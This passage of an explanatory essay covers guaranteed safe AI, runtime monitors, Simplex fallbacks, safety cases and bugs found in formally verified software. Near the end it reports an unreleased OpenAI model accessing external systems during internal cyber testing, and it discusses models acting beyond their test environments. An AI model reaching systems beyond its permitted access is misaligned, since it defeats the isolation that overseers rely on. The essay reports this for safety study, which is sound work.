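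Learning raises a further difficulty, because an agent that always considers the worst case may abandon a good plan halfway through. Say that a leak has made exactly one of two halls wet, and the agent has no probability for which. Its next job is equally likely to be in the north hall or the south hall. A job in the north hall earns 10 points if that hall is dry and 0 if it is wet. In the south hall, the fast route earns 6 if the floor is dry and 0 if it is wet, and the slow route always earns 2. The average value of each plan is:

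| Plan for the south hall | If the south hall is wet | If the north hall is wet | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3 | 3 |
| Slow route | ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 | 1 |

The fast route is therefore the better plan. The agent then learns that the job is in the south hall. If it now considers only the south hall, the fast route has a worst case of 0 and the slow route a worst case of 2, so it switches to the slow route, even though the original plan already allowed for the job being there.

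The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) represents each possibility as a weighted probability distribution λμ together with a number b. The value of an outcome f is λE_μ[f] + b. When an observation rules out part of the future, the agent adds the value of that part to b instead of discarding it. In the example, the agent adds the 5 points from the north hall to b for the possibility that the south hall is wet, and adds 0 for the other possibility. The totals are the same as in the table, so the agent sticks to the fast route.

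This consistency suits an agent meant to maximise its score, but it would make a poor safety rule. The agent drives fast into a hall that may be wet because, if that hall is wet, the other one would have earned it points. If a score of 0 meant hitting a worker, the specification would have to forbid the fast route, whatever the agent might have gained elsewhere.

Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than the best possible policy would. The researchers can list every possible outcome in problems this small, but finding the right set of outcomes for a warehouse or a hospital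 is harder.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its six levels

Dalrymple and colleagues wanted world models that could express both ordinary and Knightian uncertainty. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI requires a world model, a specification and a verifier. The specification must encode how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model must cover *all* potential future effects relevant to the specification, with conservative overapproximation where feasible.

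They sort world models into six levels by how much safety each would provide if it were successfully built. The last column of the table applies each level to the warehouse vehicle.

| Level | World model | What the makers could claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. | The vehicle did well in conditions like those in its training data. |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | The vehicle avoids the rack in the simulator. |
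| 2 | A learned program that generates causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from human experts | The chance of a collision is below some figure, if the program favours the right models. |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The same, and experts have checked each assumption about floors and brakes. |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The vehicle avoids the rack if the laws hold and the model covers the actual floor, brakes and rack. |
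| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world. | The program sends the brake command at a reading of 1.59 m or less. |

Level 5 in the table offers the most certainty but can't support any claim about collisions. Level 4 is the highest level at which the makers could promise anything about the rack. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct", and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would still need facts from observation as well as physics.

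They expect engineers to write models by hand for surroundings they know or control, as they already do for some aircraft and self-driving cars. For systems that deal with human users, the economy or sensitive ecosystems, they think AI may have to learn or write the models. But many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations. A single system can combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a weaker model of the people around it, but a proof that uses both also depends on the weaker one.

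They also suggest making different guarantees for different sets of worlds. A self-driving car would follow a full set of rules in the scenarios its designers specified. In other scenarios, a backup system would keep the car to a smaller core of safety rules, and its makers would prove this from weaker assumptions. The guarantee for the warehouse vehicle could cover prompt deliveries on floors that give at least 4 m/s², and only the absence of collisions on floors that give at least 1.5 m/s².

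### A £59 million programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has tried to put these ideas into practice. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, began in mid-2024. ARIA planned to combine scientific world models and proofs into a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It aimed for guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One group of teams would write the mathematical tools, a second would train AI to use them, and a third would apply them to real systems.

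The plan changed because AI improved faster than expected. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said he had probably been about to choose no teams for the main phase of the training work, because he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. ARIA cancelled that work and moved its £18 million budget to the tools. Later it dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the applications were meant to demonstrate a less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. This approach assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and ARIA considers that assumption disproved.

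Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. It aims instead to help AI agents produce large quantities of verified software, and later verified control systems, before the programme ends in late 2027.

The mathematical aim is still broad. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams developing languages in which people and AI systems could "soundly over approximate a wide range of application domains". The teams intend to produce a dissertation-length definition of these languages. An Oxford project on certifying AI agents is still active, while Kosoy's project on learning theory has closed. An applied team studying pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical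 models of its processes. ARIA doesn't report a proved bound on anything that could go wrong in a working supply chain.

So far the programme has produced tools, models and plans, but it has not announced a proof about what an advanced AI system will do in the physical world. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between sites such as power stations. That would be valuable, but the proof would cover only which messages the firewall lets through, and a reliable power supply depends on much else.

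Dalrymple has become less hopeful about timing. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him telling the Guardian in January 2026 that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to "materialise in time given the economic pressure". He thought the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides.

### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software testing tool that about a million developers use. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supported formal verification as one approach among several, but objected that a world model doesn't solve the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". The model's makers still have to convince him that it matches the real world well enough. He would rather they spent their time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what might go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

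Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself, and that may be all a safety proof needs. Similarly, the vehicle's proof needs only a lower limit on its braking, so it doesn't require a theory of how wet concrete behaves.

Replacing one question with another is worthwhile if the new question is easier to answer. "Will the vehicle ever hit the rack?" is hard to answer by watching the vehicle, because the answer depends on rare combinations of speed, delay and grip. "Can braking fall below 1.5 m/s²?" concerns a single number, which the engineer can measure after wetting the smoothest part of the floor. The proof covers the combinations. But a chatbot's makers gain nothing by replacing "Will this advice hurt someone?" with "Does our model include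 everything readers might do with this advice?", because the second question is at least as hard.

Threat modelling is also part of building a world model, since people have to ask what could make the vehicle skid before they know to include wet floors in the set. The two methods compete mainly for people's time, and Hatfield-Dodds may well be right that, for most AI systems today, an hour is better spent looking for unexpected dangers than proving things about expected ones.

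Ammann's own example of a useful simplification shows how much harder soundness is to achieve than practical success. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, so the simulation represented it with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann points out that the simplification has no certified limit on its error. The robot's makers didn't need such a limit, because losing a point when the springs are wrong does little harm.

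### Does a wide enough set forbid everything?

Other critics think that a set of possible worlds wide enough to be sure of including the real one would be useless, because any action would lead to disaster in at least one of those worlds. Hatfield-Dodds has also dismissed the claim that sound overapproximations can be both feasible and informative.

The preprint *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses an argument close to Rice's theorem to show that a guardrail that blocks every dangerous program an AI agent might run must also block some safe ones. It also shows that no finite list of banned programs can be complete, because there are always infinitely many dangerous programs.

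That amount may be tolerable, though. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) tests a check on changes made to neural networks during training. The check accepts a change only if it is small enough for a mathematical bound to rule out a violation.

The tiny braking network from earlier illustrates this. Its score was 0.5 + a − 3b, and for readings up to 0.75 m the score was never below 0.25, while a was at most 0.5 and b at most 0.25. If further training changes each of the numbers 0.5, 1 (the multiplier of a) and −3 by at most 0.14, the score falls by at most 0.14 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.245, so it stays above zero and the vehicle still brakes. This one calculation covers infinitely many networks, but it excludes some harmless ones, such as a network whose first number has risen from 0.5 to 1, which would only make the vehicle brake more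 readily.

The preprint's check accepted 79% of the steps in fine-tuning a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no detected safety violations. That counts against the claim that a sound check must reject nearly everything. However, the guarantee is conditional, and it covers changes to the network rather than the effects of its output on readers.

A better design can also recover much of the performance lost by covering a wide set of possible worlds. The vehicle that stopped 0.9 m short of the rack could slow to 0.5 m/s and creep forward. At that speed, it can wait until its distance reading falls to 0.19 m before braking, even on the worst floor in the range. On a dry floor, it then stops about 10 cm from the rack, and the creeping adds about a second and a half. The guarantee still covers the same set of floors, and the vehicle is close enough to use its robot arm again.

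Ammann gives a biological example of a set that is wide but still informative. She argues that we could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body. It would be enough to compare every protein the virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair would let the virus in. She accepts that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. The test would be sound only if the list of surface proteins were complete and the chemical model never missed a dangerous pair.

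The critics have a much stronger case about chatbots. If a model allows readers to react to a text in any way at all, then for every possible reply it includes a reader who hurts himself after reading it, so only a chatbot that never replies can pass. To permit useful replies, the designers have to exclude some reactions, and they need evidence about people to justify doing so. Ammann thinks that natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety, and recommends the approach for things like electrical grids and supply chains.

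### Shorter promises

Ammann also replies that a guarantee needn't last forever. The set of things that might happen grows with time. After one second, a worker who walks at up to 1.5 m/s is within 1.5 m of where she started. After a minute she may be 90 m away, so she could be anywhere in the building. A guarantee for the next second can therefore be much less restrictive than one for the next hour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a system run for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. A shorter period also means fewer steps n in the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ.

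In one design that Ammann describes, a capable but unverified controller runs the system while a simple, cautious one stands by. The proof only has to show that, about two steps ahead, the cautious controller could still take over and bring the system back to safety, rather than that every plan of the capable controller is safe. The vehicle's planner could then choose any route, as long as the vehicle would still have room to stop after the next tenth of a second.

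This works because stopping is nearly always safe for a warehouse vehicle, though one that stops in front of a fire exit is dangerous. An AI system that sends an email or publishes the design of a drug has no similar way to stop the effects afterwards. Those effects may take months to appear, so a proof about the next few seconds would not cover them. Short-horizon proofs are most useful for controlling machines, where harm comes quickly and a safe state is easy to reach.

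### Is the real world in the set?

The engineer still has to show that the real warehouse is one of those in her set. This is an empirical claim, but a weaker one than she would need for an exact model, because widening a set never makes it less likely to contain the real world. For example, "at least 1.5 m/s²" is true whenever "exactly 4 m/s²" is, and also on many days when "exactly 4 m/s²" is false.

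But she can widen it only in ways she has thought of. Her model lets the floor's grip vary but fixes the rack's position and limits the sensor's error to 0.05 m. Extending the braking range down to 1 m/s² would not cover a sheet of glass that the sensor fails to detect.

Some errors in the set do show up in use. A single stop at 1.4 m/s² would reveal that the braking range is too narrow, and a vehicle that measures its own braking could report this before it next approaches a rack.

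## Checking a proof's assumptions while the system runs

The vehicle can measure how well its brakes work while it drives, even though nobody can prove in advance that the warehouse floor will be dry. A *runtime monitor* is a program that compares what happens during operation with what the formal model allows. If something happens that the model doesn't allow, the proof no longer applies, and the system can switch to a more cautious mode, called a *fallback*.

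The hard part is deciding what to check. A good monitor has to detect a failed assumption while there is still time to respond. Monitoring the safety property itself is easy but useless, because the alarm would go off only when the vehicle hit the rack.

### Deriving the check from the proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, showed how to derive such a check from a verified model. Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller measures the water level x at least once every ε seconds and then chooses a flow f, which is positive if the tank is filling and negative if it is draining. If the maximum level is m, the controller may choose any flow that satisfies

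−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

The lower limit is the fastest the tank can drain. The upper limit is the flow that would just fill the tank in ε seconds, when the next measurement is due at the latest. A theorem prover can show that a tank that behaves like this never overflows. The monitor comes from a second use of the prover:

1. Take two successive measurements of the level, x and then x⁺, made t seconds apart.
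2. Write down the statement that some run of the verified model leads from the first state to the second.
3. Ask the prover to prove this for every possible pair of measurements. It can't, because the model rules out most pairs, but it simplifies the statement until only arithmetic is left.
4. Use that arithmetic as the monitor, and fill in the measured numbers each time the controller runs.

For the tank, the remaining conditions are that the flow was within its limits, that no more than ε seconds passed, that neither level was below zero, and that

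x⁺ = x + ft.

If a valve sticks open, the water rises faster than the controller intended and the equation fails.

Mitsch and Platzer proved that if the tank started in a permitted state and every pair of measurements has passed the check, the tank is safe now. Each pair that passes is a possible step of the model, so together the pairs form a possible run, and the original proof covers every possible run. The engineer therefore only needs to show that the model fits what has happened so far, not that it is always right.

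A *prediction monitor* checks whether the tank could overflow before the next measurement if its behaviour departs from the model by up to a set amount. Suppose the maximum level is 1, measurements are 2 seconds apart, and an unexpected inflow could add up to 0.05 per second. The inflow could raise the level by 0.1 between measurements, so the monitor rejects any command that would by itself take the level above 0.9.

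Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with a faulty controller. After 4 seconds the controller requested too high a flow, and a monitor that checks commands rejected the request and drained the tank instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds, they added an inflow of 0.05 per second that wasn't in the model. The controller's commands were all permitted, so the command monitor wasn't triggered, but the monitor that compares water levels detected the problem at 14 seconds. The extra inflow was small enough that draining the tank then kept it from overflowing.

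If the extra inflow could be any size, the tank might overflow between two measurements, and no monitor could prevent it. Mitsch and Platzer accept that they can't guarantee safety without some limit on how far the real system departs from the model. Their method still relies on an assumption about the world, but a weaker one than that the model is right. It assumes only that the real system stays within that limit until the next check.

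The checks take little computation. For a water tank, a cruise control, a speed-limit system and a ground robot, Mitsch and Platzer's software derived command monitors in at most 24 seconds each, and the longest contained 163 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. The monitors calculate with ranges that contain the exact values, so rounding can make them too cautious but not too lenient. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proof to the program the computer actually executes and tested the resulting monitors on ordinary commercial robots.

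### Testing the vehicle's brakes

The original vehicle theorem assumes that full braking slows the vehicle by at least 4 m/s². Suppose the vehicle is braking fully, and its speed changes from v to v⁺ in t seconds. The model allows this if there is some braking rate b of at least 4 for which v⁺ = v − bt. Eliminating b leaves the condition

v⁺ ≤ v − 4t.

On a wet floor where braking gives only 1.5 m/s², the speed falls from 2 to 1.85 m/s in a tenth of a second. The condition requires 1.6 m/s or less, so the monitor raises the alarm.

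But if the vehicle first brakes at a reading of 0.75 m, the alarm comes too late, since the brakes are already fully on and the vehicle will hit the rack anyway. It has to test its brakes earlier. A reading of 1.59 m is far enough away to stop on any floor that gives at least 1.5 m/s², so the engineer could program the following test for a vehicle approaching at 2 m/s:

- At a reading of 1.59 m, the vehicle applies its brakes and waits 0.1 s for them to take full effect.
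- It then measures how much its speed falls over the next 0.1 s.
- If the speed falls by at least 0.4 m/s, the vehicle releases the brakes, continues without speeding up, and brakes again at 0.75 m.
- Otherwise it keeps braking until it stops.

On the wet floor, the vehicle fails the test but stops before the rack because it started braking in time. On a floor that allows a deceleration of exactly 4 m/s², it passes and continues at 1.6 m/s. If the brakes take the full 0.1 s to act each time, it stops between 0.22 and 0.32 m from the rack, close enough for its arm to reach the shelf. A vehicle that always braked to a stop from 1.59 m would end up about 0.9 m away on the same floor.

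If the floor fails the test, the guarantee now requires it to allow braking at only 1.5 m/s². If the floor passes, the rest of the way to the rack must also allow at least 4 m/s², and the vehicle hasn't tested that part yet. A puddle right in front of the rack would then cause a collision. The engineer still faces Hume's problem, since she has to assume that the untested floor is like the tested floor, but only for about a metre of concrete, which she can inspect.

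### The Simplex architecture

Engineers often combine a monitor and a fallback in an arrangement called the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test complex new controllers safely on critical systems. An unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the system, a simple controller is available to handle dangerous situations, and a monitor determines which one has control.

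The monitor needs the set of states from which the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety. If the vehicle's simple controller just applies the brakes, these are the states where the measured distance to the rack is more than the stopping distance plus the sensor error. On a floor that allows braking at 1.5 m/s², that sum is 1.58 m at 2 m/s and 0.48 m at 1 m/s. The braking program that overrode the self-modifying planner was a basic version of Simplex, and so was Ammann's design with a cautious controller on standby.

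The set of recoverable states is difficult to calculate for most machines, so engineers approximate it. A sound overapproximation of what the world might do includes extra possibilities, but this approximation has to err on the side of leaving states out. If it includes a state from which the simple controller can't recover, the monitor may wait too long to switch to that controller. If it leaves out too many recoverable states, the simple controller takes over unnecessarily and the system performs badly.

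A Simplex monitor normally protects against a bad controller but assumes that the world behaves as the model predicts. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex monitors also check whether the system complies with the rest of the model, including its physics. The vehicle needs both kinds of protection because an unsafe command from the planner or a wet floor could cause a collision.

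### A delivery robot and a fighter jet

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applied Simplex to a wheeled robot that follows a path. The unverified controller was a machine-learning program trained to imitate another controller. Before the robot set off, the researchers calculated, for various conditions, the states from which the backup controller could return it to the path. While the robot moved, the monitor only had to select the results that fitted the current conditions, instead of doing the whole calculation.

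They tested the system first in a simulation of the equations, then in a more realistic simulator that included effects the equations left out, and finally on a physical robot. They report that it stayed safe when they introduced faults and that it protected the robot from the learned controller's mistakes. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, which was still less than a tenth of the time between control commands. A guarantee has to use the worst case, which was nearly 150 times the average here, and a longer test might have found an even slower decision.

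*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used on a modified F-16 fighter jet with a human pilot. A computer repeatedly simulates what would happen if the jet began a backup manoeuvre now, such as returning to level flight. It calculates how close the jet would come to breaking a limit during the manoeuvre, and whether the jet would end up in a state where the backup controller could keep it safe indefinitely. For example, a jet 300 m above its minimum altitude that would lose 250 m while levelling out has a margin of 50 m.

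The pilot has full control while the margin is large. As the margin shrinks, the computer gradually mixes the pilot's commands with those of the backup manoeuvre, and it can override the pilot completely. Simplex instead switches from one controller to the other.

The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The aircraft always stayed within its limits on altitude, the forces acting on it and the area where it was allowed to fly, even in tests where the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample, 14 successes would support only an upper limit of about one failure in five, so most of the confidence has to come from the proof and from evidence for the aircraft model. The flights show that the method can run on a real jet, and they could have revealed errors in the model. The Air Force Test Center has also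 used this aircraft to test safety rules meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users.

### Where monitors fail

A monitor can use only what its sensors measure. If the vehicle calculates its speed from how fast its wheels turn, locked wheels may give a measured speed of zero while the vehicle is still sliding towards the rack, and the monitor would register this as excellent braking. If the distance sensor can't detect a sheet of glass, all the readings will be exactly what the model predicts for an empty aisle. When a variable isn't measured, a check can establish at most that some permitted value would explain the readings. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems with such variables, but someone still has to know that the variable exists.

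Adding a second sensor or program helps only if it doesn't fail in the same way as the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the architecture to perception, warns that traditional backups remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned components. It recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. According to *GURU*, the nuclear industry has a similar worry about software, because identical copies of a program contain the same bugs.

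The requirement gap also affects monitors. Many monitors for self-driving cars check for things like collisions and leaving the road, but a car could pass every collision check and still enter a restricted area. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a framework that instead checks whether a command would leave the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget.

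A correct warning may come too late. For a vehicle moving at 2 m/s, each tenth of a second of delay adds 0.2 m to its stopping distance, and people need longer to react. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor for test pilots who perform aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. The monitor has to predict danger early enough for the pilot to abort the manoeuvre. The researchers calibrate its warnings on simulated flights using conformal prediction, so its statistical guarantee depends on real flights resembling the simulated ones.

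The system also needs a safe state to go to. The warehouse vehicle can stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Singletary and colleagues' theorem assumes a set of states in which the backup controller can keep the aircraft safe forever. Level flight may be such a state in the model, but a real aircraft will eventually run out of fuel. Stopping a hospital ventilator could kill the patient, so its fallback would have to keep the patient breathing.

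A fallback can't reverse permanent harm, such as a learning agent entering a trap it can't escape. For an AI system that sends emails, the monitor would have to check each message before it goes out, which would again require a formal test for harmful advice.

### Does a monitor concede the argument?

One might object that engineers with a real guarantee wouldn't need a monitor. They seem to admit that the system might not be safe when they plan for the proof's assumptions to fail.

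The original assumptions might fail, but the guarantee can cover the whole arrangement of planner, monitor and fallback instead of the planner alone. A second theorem, with different assumptions, establishes that the vehicle that tests its brakes is safe on some floors where the first theorem does not apply. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly describes the monitoring layer as a way to limit what the learned controller may do once the assumptions behind it stop holding, not as a way to make the controller fully verifiable.

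*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* treats monitoring as an extra defence against errors in the world model. It suggests that a monitor could have watched the table-tennis robot for signs that its three-spring model of the rubber was wrong, and switched to a backup controller. Such a monitor would be useful even without a proved limit on the model's error, but it wouldn't be a guarantee.

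A monitor's benefit depends on how often it and the fallback fail when needed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the floor is too slippery for the original theorem at one stop in 100. The monitor misses one in 50 of these cases, and the fallback fails in one in 100 of the cases it catches. If all the other assumptions hold, the chance of a collision is at most about 3 in 10,000 per stop, compared with an upper limit of 1 in 100 without the monitor. These figures need evidence from slippery floors, where the monitor might do much worse than on dry ones. If locked wheels cause the monitor to miss every slippery floor, the upper limit is 1 in 100 again.

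No monitor can provide an unconditional guarantee, as the objection says, but some conditional guarantees are better than others. Replacing an assumption that often fails with one that rarely does improves the guarantee, provided that the fallback doesn't depend on the assumption that has just failed.

### Safety cases

Someone has to keep track of all these assumptions, and in many dangerous industries this is one purpose of a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A proof can be part of a safety case, along with test results, inspections and records of past use.

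A useful safety case lists each assumption with the evidence for it and the conditions under which it would no longer be justified. For the vehicle that tests its brakes, part of the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle never exceeds 2 m/s. | Tests of the speed limiter | A new motor or new motor software |
| Full braking gives at least 1.5 m/s². | Stops on the smoothest part of the floor after wetting it | A measured stop below 1.5 m/s², new tyres or an oil spill |
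| The distance reading is within 0.05 m. | Comparison with a tape measure | A damaged sensor, or racks made of a material that nobody tested |
| A floor that passes the brake test grips as well near the rack. | Inspection of the aisle and roof | A leak or spill near the rack |

The vehicle can detect some of the events in the last column itself, such as a weak stop. A person has to notice others, such as the warehouse buying glass shelves. The table, like the list of assumptions in a proof, leaves out anything its author overlooked.

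A safety case needs revising after deployment. Krentsel and colleagues recommend stating important assumptions explicitly, monitoring them and recording each version, because models go out of date as software, hardware and procedures change. They propose an outer loop around the usual cycle of writing and verifying software. When a program misbehaves in use, people use the evidence to correct the requirements, the model or the tests, and then the program has to pass the checks again. AI can help find the problems, but people keep authority over the most important judgements.

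Feakins and colleagues say the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems is still in its early stages. Such a case might have to cover training as well as release, since a model can act on other computers while its developers are still training or testing it. One assumption would be that the model can't reach anything outside its test environment, and any outside connection would make that assumption false.

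According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. In response, OpenAI tightened its controls on model isolation, network access and permissions. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards. Pausing is a reasonable fallback for a training run because a model that isn't running can't do anything new, but it comes too late for any outside system the model has already reached.

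## How proved and isolated systems have failed in use

Some formally verified programs have been in use for more than a decade, and several research teams have tried hard to break them. Their results show fairly clearly which parts of such programs go wrong. Compilers are a good first example because one has a proof and many others do the same job without one.

### A verified compiler and ten others

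A compiler translates the program that a person writes into instructions for a processor. If the compiler has a bug, a correct program may do the wrong thing, and reading the program won't reveal the fault. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a three-year search for such bugs in 11 compilers for the programming language C.

Researchers built a tool called Csmith that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority's, that compiler was probably wrong. The comparison makes sense only if each program has a single correct output. But the C standard has 191 kinds of behaviour that leave a program without any defined meaning, and 52 more that a compiler may handle in several ways. Much of Csmith's complexity comes from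 ensuring that its programs don't depend on any of them.

The researchers reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert comes with a proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program they translate.

Six of CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in its front end, an early stage that nobody had verified. In one, the front end mishandled a comparison with a negative number, so a function returned 0 instead of 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of a processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The developers had assumed, outside the proof, that the next tool in the chain would reject any number that was too big. It did, which prevented any harm.

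The verified stages did much better. Csmith was designed mainly to test a compiler's middle stage, which rearranges a program to make it run faster. It found bugs there in every compiler tested except CompCert. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly in response to the bug reports. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in the study for which Csmith could find no wrong code, despite about six years of processor time on it.

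The random programs contained no text strings, recursion or floating-point numbers (the usual way to store fractions), so these results don't cover everything a C programmer might write. Testing also greatly improved some compilers that had no proof. In an experiment with a million random programs, version 2.4 of the LLVM compiler produced wrong code for about 7.5% of them. Version 2.8 did so for only about two in a million, after its developers had fixed dozens of bugs that Csmith had found. This comparison probably overstates LLVM's improvement, because Csmith also generated the programs used in the experiment. A proof about a compiler stage also covers programs that no test generator would produce.

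Yang and colleagues also pointed out that a faulty compiler could undermine the proof of the seL4 kernel, which at the time covered the kernel's C code. A later proof about the binary code removes this danger for the processors it covers.

### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which have to agree about it even when messages get lost or machines crash. Programmers find such systems notoriously difficult to get right. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. For more than eight months they read the code, interfered with network messages and disk operations, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found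 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved program to the network, disk and memory | 11 | A server cut its old backup short before the new one was safely on the disk. |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool accepted any program if the theorem prover crashed. |
| Specifications | 2 | A check on a program could never fail. |
| Protocols (the rules by which the computers agree) | 0 | |

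Many of the missing premises were mundane. Verdi's programmers assumed that a single read from the network would return a whole request, but sometimes it returned only part of one, and the server crashed. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Chapar's developers answered that their guarantee holds if the communication properties they had stated hold. They were right, but the method the servers used lacked those properties, so the guarantee did not apply to them, just as the vehicle theorem does not apply on a wet floor.

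One crash happened in code that a tool had generated from a verified program. When one of Verdi's computers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on another ran out of the memory reserved for it. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory it would need. So a proved component can still fail if its formal model leaves out a limited resource such as memory.

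A bug in IronFleet's specification illustrates the requirement gap. The specification didn't forbid a server from carrying out the same request twice. IronFleet's program contained code to prevent this, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. If the request were a bank transfer, a customer could have paid twice. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't cover repeated requests. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

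The faulty check in Chapar's example program tested a condition the program had already established two lines earlier. Like Ladkin's specification, it was equivalent to TRUE, but its author had made it so by accident.

The tool bugs are more worrying because they can invalidate the proof itself. IronFleet came with a theorem prover that crashed at startup because it was packaged with incompatible libraries. The tool that ran the prover did not detect the crash and reported success, even for programs containing a plainly false statement. The researchers found no bugs in the parts of the verifiers that reason about proofs. A small, trustworthy proof checker is therefore not enough if the script that reads its result is faulty.

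### How much did the proofs help?

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used, unverified distributed systems. Of the 555 bugs in their sample, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one of these. They had found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, despite searching specifically for them.

The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger, have far more users to report bugs, and had their bugs counted differently. They explain the absence of protocol bugs by arguing that a mistake in a verified component survives only if the specification or the verifier contains a matching mistake. For example, if a programmer forgets a case, verification will usually catch it unless the specification omits the same case.

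The same figures show that a proof may cover only a small part of a finished product. The 12 protocol bugs were about 2% of the sample, while about 70% of the bugs were in the storage and management tools, which included many features not verified in any of the three prototypes. A company that replaced its protocol code with a perfect version would still have had to deal with nearly all of the reported bugs, though the change might be worthwhile because a protocol bug can make every copy of the data wrong.

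In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2017) objected that formally verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques. He wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for given resources. That is a fair question, and neither study answers it. LLVM's improvement suggests that determined testing can achieve a lot, but people were still finding protocol bugs in the four unverified systems after years of testing and use.

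The proofs probably explain much of the pattern, because unverified compilers had plenty of bugs in the middle stage and unverified distributed systems had bugs in their protocols. Part of the pattern may also arise because developers choose to verify the parts that are easiest to define exactly, which might have had few bugs anyway.

Fonseca and colleagues also built a set of tests aimed only at the assumptions and the tools, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines of code where proved and unproved parts meet, few enough to test thoroughly.

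### A dispute over cryptographic code

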